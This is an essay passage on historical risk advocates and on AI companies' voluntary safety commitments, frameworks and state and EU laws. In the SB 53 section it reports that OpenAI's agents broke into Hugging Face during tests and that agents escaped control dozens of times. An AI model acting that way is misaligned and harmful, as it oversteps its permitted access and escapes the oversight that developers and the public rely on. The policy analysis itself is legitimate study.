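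By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered and Szilard was trying to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan. The first version of his petition, preserved as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war and got 59 signatures at the Chicago laboratory. Szilard softened it to win more support, and the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 70 signatures, including his own.

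Truman never saw Szilard's petition. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels, then held on to it until August, when an assistant at the War Department filed it as secret. Ord blames James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, but the museum's account is more convincing because it traces the document from hand to hand. Byrnes had already refused to pass on an earlier memorandum from Szilard. Few of the signers could continue in weapons work, and many couldn't get a security clearance.

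Szilard was as persistent in 1945 as in 1939. But in 1939 and 1940 he needed the agreement of only one or two colleagues at a time, each of whom could simply hold back a paper. By 1945 the government had spent nearly $2 billion, the physicists had already handed over everything they might have withheld, and the decision whether to use the bomb belonged to a president Szilard couldn't reach.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

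In September 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that eventually reached more than 40 countries. The agency assigned it to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined about a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research and sent the application back as incomplete.

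The manufacturer, Merrell, appealed to her superiors, but they backed her. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Late that year a doctor in Germany and another in Australia independently linked thalidomide to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. FDA historian John Swann says in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide. About 17 were in the United States, and roughly ten of those came from samples that Merrell had given to more than a thousand doctors in what it called an investigation.

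A less stubborn reviewer than Kelsey could easily have let the 60 days run out. The Cato Institute (2024) correctly calls it a myth that the agency had already rejected thalidomide, since the review was still open and might well have ended in approval. But Kelsey only needed to delay approval for a little over a year, until the evidence from abroad arrived. If thalidomide had been harmless, few people would know of her, and the same decision would have kept a good sedative from patients for a year.

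The law that followed came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. Drug companies and the American Medical Association opposed it, and the White House did not support it. In the spring of 1962, the cardiologist Helen Taussig told Congress about the birth defects, but the press took little notice. In July, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to *The Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. President Kennedy signed the law in October.

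Political scientists call this a focusing event, a sudden and visible accident or near miss that puts a risk on the political agenda. The facts alone had not been enough. They had been available for months before Kefauver's staff found a heroine to build the story around. Congress had passed its previous major drug law after a similar event. Bills had stalled for years until 1937, when a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans.

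Kefauver had cared most about lowering prices, but Congress removed most of the provisions meant to do that before passing his bill, according to *Orphans in the Market*. The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the agency's explicit approval. Clarke adds in *50 Years Ago* that the agency got 180 days for each review instead of 60. The main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the thalidomide near miss, because the drug did work as a sedative.

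In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the law also sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their spending on medicines. Patients don't know when they are going without a drug that nobody developed, so this kind of harm rarely produces a focusing event.

### Ralph Nader and car safety

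By the mid-1960s about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. On November 30, 1965, a 32-year-old lawyer named Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of knowingly selling cars with dangerous designs. Just over nine months later President Johnson signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The history website article *Ralph Nader's "Unsafe at Any Speed" hits bookstores* (2010) credits the book with prompting that law and the seat-belt laws of 49 states. The second claim is overstated, because no state required drivers to wear seat belts until New York did in 1984.

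Even the federal law had earlier roots. Senator Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before the book came out. According to the Pop History Dig, his staff found that Nader knew the subject unusually well and took him on as an unpaid adviser. General Motors then made Nader famous through its clumsy response to his criticism, which became the focusing event. The company hired a private detective to look into his politics, his drinking and his relations with women, and in March 1966 its president had to answer for this before Ribicoff's subcommittee. Time reported that the detective's agents had tried to follow Nader into the Senate Office Building.

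Congress would probably have passed some law within a few years even without Nader, because a senator was already working on it and deaths were rising. Nader most likely made the law come sooner and also made it stronger by supplying technical detail that the industry would have preferred to keep out of the hearings.

In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA, the agency that sets the standards, estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The estimate includes features that carmakers had adopted voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 per cent of the net benefits to the legal requirements and the rest to voluntary adoption. So more than a third of the net benefits would have come without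 the requirements, or perhaps somewhat less, because a company that expects a rule may adopt a feature voluntarily.

Nader's own share is smaller again. Suppose he brought the law forward by two years, and every later safety feature came two years earlier as a result. The total up to 2019 would then be higher by about two years of benefits at the latest rate:

2 × 40,000 = 80,000 deaths prevented.

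Counting only the 63 per cent attributable to the requirements leaves about 50,000. The true figure is probably lower, though still remarkable for one person, because some later features, such as electronic stability control, were not possible until the technology existed, whatever Congress did.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers who feel safer take more risks, which could undermine the whole calculation. Similarly, aircraft owners took fewer risks once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts. The assistant could find no benefit from the regulation.

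Later work has mostly contradicted Peltzman. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other studies that found large reductions in deaths among people inside cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated the original model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offsetting. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, also found no significant evidence of it, but they found that wearing belts saves significantly fewer lives than the figure NHTSA was using. The standards almost certainly saved a great many lives, though the official total may be too high.

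### Rowland, Molina and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Many of their colleagues disliked it when the two men then campaigned publicly for a ban.

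Other people were close to the same discovery. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had described how chlorine from rockets and volcanoes could break down ozone. Someone else would probably have connected the two findings within a few years. Rowland was harder to replace as a campaigner, because he persisted for more than a decade while the industry attacked his work.

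Americans soon bought fewer spray cans, some manufacturers switched to other propellants, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. CFCs had cheap substitutes in spray cans but not in refrigerators, foams or electronics cleaning, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was growing again.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop if credible evidence showed they were harmful. It looked for substitutes but largely shelved the work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 it publicly backed international limits. Some historians see this as self-interest, since DuPont was well placed to sell the more expensive replacements, which nobody would buy while CFCs were cheap and legal. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

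DuPont's interest explains why it changed position better than it explains when. The company had much the same interest in 1980 and did nothing. By 1986 an environmental group had sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs, and DuPont faced a possible US law that would leave its European competitors free to keep selling them. British scientists had also reported in May 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Negotiators still lacked proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. It came within months. DuPont promised in March 1988 to stop making the gases, and governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990.

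A simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues suggests that without any controls about two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Rowland and Molina deserve only part of the credit for preventing this, because without them the hole would still have appeared in the measurements and other chemists would have looked for the cause. But those chemists would have started ten years later, with no diplomatic talks under way and fewer measurements to work from. Rowland and Molina probably brought action forward by several years, at a time when hundreds of thousands of tonnes of CFCs were entering the air each year.

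The Montreal Protocol resembles a race in which all competitors must meet the same minimum safety standard. DuPont had resisted giving up CFCs alone, but it gave up very little by accepting a rule that also bound its rivals.

### Asilomar

Biologists restrained themselves before any law required it. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger researcher who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, phoned him to object. Berg asked around, found he couldn't rule out the danger, and dropped the experiment.

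In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976, and any laboratory that ignored them could lose its federal funding.

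The rules were later relaxed because of both new evidence and researchers' self-interest. The standard laboratory bacterium turned out to survive poorly in the human gut, and mice exposed to bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA generally stayed free of infection. Researchers also resented the restrictions. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to produce human insulin flew to a British military laboratory because the team had no room at home that met the required standard. Genentech, a young company, won the race using synthetic DNA, which was less restricted under the guidelines. Scientists lobbied against more than a dozen bills in Congress that would have made the controls binding, and none passed. By the early 1980s most of these experiments needed no special approval.

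Relaxing the rules seems to have been right, since no known disaster followed. Asilomar therefore doesn't show whether scientists would have kept to the rules if the danger had been real and the potential profits had been large from the start. The full pause lasted seven months and involved a few dozen laboratories that mostly depended on the same public funds. Asilomar is good evidence that a few respected people can start a pause, and Pollack's phone call suggests that the first of them needn't be famous.

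### Technologies that countries gave up

The strict argument that technology is inevitable implies that no powerful technology stays unbuilt for long. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected publicly documented cases that seem to contradict this, some of which appear in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He had no complete list of possible technologies to sample from, so his cases are candidates for closer study, and he describes the project as unfinished.

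Maas separates delays from deliberate refusals. He attributes the delays to causes such as local taste, bureaucratic rivalry, mistaken beliefs about the law, and earlier investments that drew money elsewhere. For example, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The refusals include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries have started or considered. Since nine countries have nuclear weapons today, at least 22 stopped before acquiring them or gave them up.

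One objection is that people drop most technologies because they don't work or aren't profitable. Some of the delays also look doubtful as examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were heavy and gave cars a short range. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it.

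Sorting some of the refusals by this test leaves fewer strong cases:

| Technology | Did it work? | Was it worth having? | What seems to have ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear-powered aircraft | Never flew under nuclear power | No, missiles did the job better | Cost and the danger of radiation |
| Project Excalibur, a space laser powered by a nuclear explosion | Not convincingly in tests | Doubtful | Technical failure and changing priorities |
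| American rainmaking over Vietnam | Uncertain | Doubtful | Press exposure |
| OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network | Never built | Probably | Rivalry between ministries |
| American biological weapons | Yes, in field trials | Disputed, given nuclear weapons | President Nixon's decision in 1969 |
| Sweden's nuclear weapons | Almost certainly could have | Disputed | Cost, public opposition and Western protection |
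| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Yes, it had built six | Less so after the Cold War | A safer region and a change of regime |

The American, South African and Swedish cases are the best evidence against inevitability. The United States gave up working biological weapons, South Africa gave up working nuclear weapons, and Sweden could almost certainly have built a nuclear bomb but didn't. Advocates contributed to the American and Swedish decisions. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed Nixon's advisers to give up biological weapons, and women in Sweden's governing party campaigned against the bomb. But each government also had a military reason to think it didn't need the weapons. The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, did not follow the American example. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

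The United States stopped its rainmaking in Vietnam in 1972, after journalists had exposed it. Maas credits treaties with ending weather control in the Vietnam era, but the treaty against such methods came five years after the rainmaking stopped. It may have kept the practice from returning.

Maas reasonably argues that past restraint is easy to overlook. After a country abandons a technology, people tend to assume that it would never have worked, even if the real reason was fear or public pressure. Unbuilt machines also leave few traces, so historians may undercount them. He doesn't think this makes restraint easy for AI. Past restraint was more likely when a technology needed a long and uncertain effort with no profit along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. Frontier AI companies earn money from each new model, and several of them are competing.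 His cases therefore offer more hope for keeping AI out of a particular use, such as the control of nuclear weapons, than for stopping its development.

### Warnings that nobody heeded

Szilard, Kelsey, Nader and Rowland are famous partly because later events justified them. Other people gave equally sound warnings that changed very little for decades.

In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new additive for petrol. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, and the companies suspended sales. At a government conference in 1925, Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. After a short study of garage workers and drivers, an official committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s,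 and banned it for ordinary cars in 1996. Even then, an important reason for the phase-out was that lead ruined the catalytic converters carmakers were fitting to meet other pollution rules.

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898. Britain didn't require any dust control in asbestos factories until 1931, when it required some, and didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Deane was right and had official standing, but the disease took decades to appear and mostly affected workers with little power.

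Advocates who raised false alarms or gave up early are even harder to find in histories. Ord warns that his list of people who shaped the atomic bomb has the same bias, favouring those who turned out to have large effects over those who merely tried.

Studying only successful campaigners can be badly misleading. Suppose that 200 people campaign against various dangers, 180 of them are very persistent, and 5 per cent succeed whether they are persistent or not. Nine of the ten who succeed are persistent, so a historian who studied only them would conclude that persistence explains their success. But 171 of the 190 who fail are also persistent, which is the same 90 per cent.

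### What the successes had in common

The successful advocates usually worked where a few people could decide the matter, or where delay was enough. Kelsey could stop a drug by finding its application incomplete. Szilard could keep a secret by persuading one author, but he failed when he needed to persuade a president.

Kefauver and Ribicoff were already working on their issues before the public cared, and diplomats had been negotiating about ozone for years before Montreal. When a focusing event created an opportunity, they had a bill or a draft treaty ready. The changes were also fairly cheap to make, or applied to all competitors at once. Carmakers could pass on the cost of seat belts because their rivals had to fit them too.

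Leaded petrol is a useful check on this list because its critics had a dramatic accident, eminent scientists and a national conference, and still lost. They had no ally like Kefauver, who already had a bill in Congress, and the industry paid for most of the research on lead over the next forty years. This fits the idea that an accident achieves little without a prepared ally in government, but it is easy to find an explanation once the outcome is known. A fairer test would list warnings before anyone knew which would succeed, as Baumgartner and colleagues did with lobbying issues, and compare what happened to all of them.

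These cases show that one person can change the outcome, since a different reviewer could have let thalidomide onto the American market in 1960 if Kelsey hadn't been assigned the application. But there are only a few cases, chosen because people remember them, so they can't show how likely an advocate is to succeed or which of the conditions matters most. They do give someone working on AI safety a reason to draft a specific proposal and find an official who wants it before the next accident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

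## What AI companies have done under promises and laws

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and nine more signed over the next year. The companies promised, for example, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights (the files needed to run a model) from theft. The commitments had no legal force, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

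### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024. Two researchers each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

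The average company met about 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 23 per cent, because Palantir gets full marks in one of its tables but none in the text. Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35 per cent on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The best result was 92 per cent, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default.

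A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could score zero and still have excellent security. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to withhold security details that could help thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

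The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether signing changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Two extra months are unlikely to explain that gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had the same problem because companies chose whether to join. A better test would have scored the same companies before they signed, along with companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, over the same period.

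### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks. METR, then called ARC Evals, had promoted the idea and advised Anthropic on it. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Governments then took up the idea at a summit in Seoul that May, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each also promised to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

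METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve signatories that have published a framework. Three had done so before Seoul, and nine of the other 17 did so after signing. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The dates would have been more spread out if the companies had followed only their own schedules, so the Seoul deadline almost certainly affected when they published, and it may be why some of them published at all. However, critics noticed at the time that some of the new policies let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals were less careful.

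Other companies missed the deadline. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took six. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed at Seoul, but neither had published a framework by June 2026. Google had a framework, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing the model's safety results. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and the company denied it.

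The latest independent ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows the seven of those companies that signed at Seoul.

| Company | White House indicators met by end of 2024 | First framework | Grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | September 2023 | B− |
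| OpenAI | 83% | December 2023 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | May 2024 | C |
| Meta | 67% | February 2025 | C− |
| xAI | Did not sign | February 2025 (draft) | D |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D− |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The companies that published frameworks earliest also have the best ones, as one would expect if the most careful companies went first. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, have no framework, and received a D− and an F. Z.ai and Mistral signed but have no framework, and they received the same grades, so signing without publishing a framework made little difference to a company's grade.

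The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral judge. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. But that indicator doesn't count towards the framework grades, which the experts themselves decided. Like Wang and colleagues, the experts had to rely mostly on what companies disclose.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading companies now follow a written process to test for dangerous abilities, work with outside testers and pay for reports of security flaws. But few of their thresholds are numbers that an outsider could check, and almost no company gets a fully independent review of its own tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

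### Anthropic's third version

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised that if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, it would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. A later version added an exception under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was passing the same threshold without similar safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3, which dropped the promise to pause on its own. The company now says it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to a public list of safety goals and to regular risk reports, some with outside review. METR commented on the automated-research section of one such report under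 this system.

One reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped in 2023, that tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help.

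The first reason holds in the 2013 race model but is much weaker in Gan's, where one company's restraint still reduces the total risk. Anthropic's reasoning therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from being first and how much each company adds separately. Anthropic would still consider a delay if its lead were large enough to allow one, which is also when the 2013 model favours delay.

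An expert on the index's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat can't have caused all of the weakening, because ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had given itself room to adjust its safeguards to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. All four companies had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within their own limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

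Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped develop the idea of these policies, has defended them in an online exchange with critics. He accepted that they would not cause a pause under present conditions, but thought campaigning for an immediate pause had never been a promising way to get one either. In his view, the policies considerably changed what companies do, because companies now test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards to match. He also thought the policies had prepared the way for laws.

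One critic argued that the effort spent on these policies should have gone into campaigning for direct regulation and measures to slow AI development. The critic first suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 had revolved around its policy. Karnofsky, who was defending the policy, thought this estimate was far too high. He said the policy had given the work a structure, but much of the work would have made sense without it. The critic then lowered the estimate to between 15 and 20 per cent.

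These are guesses by two well-informed people, but both imply that most of Anthropic's safety work would have happened anyway. The policy's effect is easier to see in particular decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, so it added stronger filters against such use and tighter security for the weights. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent under its own framework. These safeguards took a lot of engineering and sometimes blocked harmless questions, but both companies could still release their products.

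So the evidence fits both readings. The policies led companies to take precautions that left them able to compete, and Anthropic withdrew the promise that might have stopped it from competing. That supports the careful fatalist, who expects companies to concede only what doesn't slow them much. But Anthropic has accepted other large costs. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted military use of its model. Losing a customer costs money but doesn't by itself put a company behind in research, so competition may make companies much less willing to slow their research than to give up revenue.

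Nobody can say what the critic's alternative would have achieved, since there was only one history. Karnofsky's claim about laws is easier to check.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Its provisions included bans on deploying some models, compulsory audits and a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). In 2025 Wiener introduced a much milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

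The main duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when it releases a new model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework. Another firm, McGuireWoods (2025), says companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

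Karnofsky's argument is strong here because SB 53 makes the safety framework a legal duty. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, and keep them from stopping under competitive pressure. For those companies, the new parts were the private summaries, the reporting deadlines and the penalties for misleading the public.

Advocates took a direct part in making the law. An analysis by the California State Assembly names three sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Sponsors of California bills often help draft them. The analysis also lists what supporters lost. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, kept the assessments of internal models out of public view, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

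SB 53's limit to actual harm mattered within a year. The law requires a company to report that it lost control of a model only if this caused death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, but the earlier wording might have required the company to report it.

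In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts that the company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. OpenAI's own recent conduct would have triggered the duty it proposed, which makes the break-in a good candidate for a focusing event. A sceptic could say that the proposal let OpenAI look responsible at little risk, because the legislative session was almost over. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53, still listed incident reporting among the things California needed to improve.

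The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 came earlier, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). Under the framework, that called for protection against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which required the additional protection only if a model could also act independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The break-in five months later was the sort of behaviour that such protection is meant to prevent, but it involved other models in a test, so it doesn't prove the group right about this release.

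The dispute points to a weakness in SB 53, which requires a company to follow a framework that the company writes and can rewrite, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A vague promise is legally safer than a demanding one, so the law may encourage companies to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But it gave other reasons, and OpenAI had loosened its framework before the law passed, so both changes can be explained without the law. The incentive will remain until a legislature sets minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain.

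California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December 2026. When the state sued OpenAI in November over the break-in, it used its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below the maximum under SB 53. But the state is also asking the court to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged violations.

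The investigation had already produced information that the disclosure law had not. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 cases public. These are the state's allegations, and the two totals may count incidents differently. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the state's figures are right, investigators with a subpoena learned of about three times as many cases as OpenAI had made public.

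Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 was supposed to generate evidence for later laws. The public has seen little of that evidence so far. The quarterly summaries are confidential, and the state will publish its first anonymised incident figures in 2027.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate, would originally have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

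The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company could have breached it by December 2026. Its duties largely overlap with California's, so it is hard to attribute any early preparation to New York's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as sharing the same core elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three states have therefore put into law the kind of safety framework that Anthropic first wrote for itself in 2023.

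Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each such model before selling it in Europe, and in most cases to use independent outside evaluators. The EU can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

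OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing is legal, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Europe has been slow to apply these rules. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, three weeks before the duties began. The European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, to as late as August 2028, but left the duties on frontier models in place.

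xAI provides the best evidence that the Act changed something. It had missed its own deadline for a final framework, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report. In August, less than three weeks after the European duties began, it published both. Criticism from researchers at other companies may have contributed, and xAI had promised a framework long before. Still, a legal date achieved in weeks what the company's own promise had not.

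The reports that companies send to the AI Office are mostly private, so it is hard to know what else they have done differently. Mistral, for example, has published no framework but may have given one to the regulator. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have been fined for breaking these rules. In January 2026, after Grok users produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Like California, it used a law it already had the staff and powers to enforce.

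### Leaders and laggards

The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in late 2025 and again in mid-2026, a period in which SB 53 took effect and European enforcement came closer. Meta's grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell, including those of OpenAI and xAI. This suggests that the new laws did not raise the baseline quickly, but the comparison is rough. The institute added indicators on military use and real-world harm that could have pulled grades down, and experts may expect more of companies as models become more capable.

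The institute did find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Four of the five also promised less about pausing. A law that requires a framework can make companies publish more without preventing them from weakening their promises.

The laws mostly required what the leading companies already did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before any law required them, and had published safety results for their models. The laws added private reports to governments, which could matter a good deal if officials have the skill to use them. They also made it riskier for companies to abandon a practice entirely or lie about it.

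The weakest companies have improved what they publish more than the leaders have. xAI and Meta now have longer frameworks, but both wrote their first ones to meet the Seoul deadline, so the laws can explain at most the later improvements. Meta also made progress while refusing to sign the European code. The experts found that xAI had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release a model, and they gave the company a failing grade overall. Mistral, the company most exposed to European law, came last. The laws have probably changed what the weakest companies publish more than what the leaders publish, but there is little evidence that they have changed how the weakest companies handle a dangerous model.

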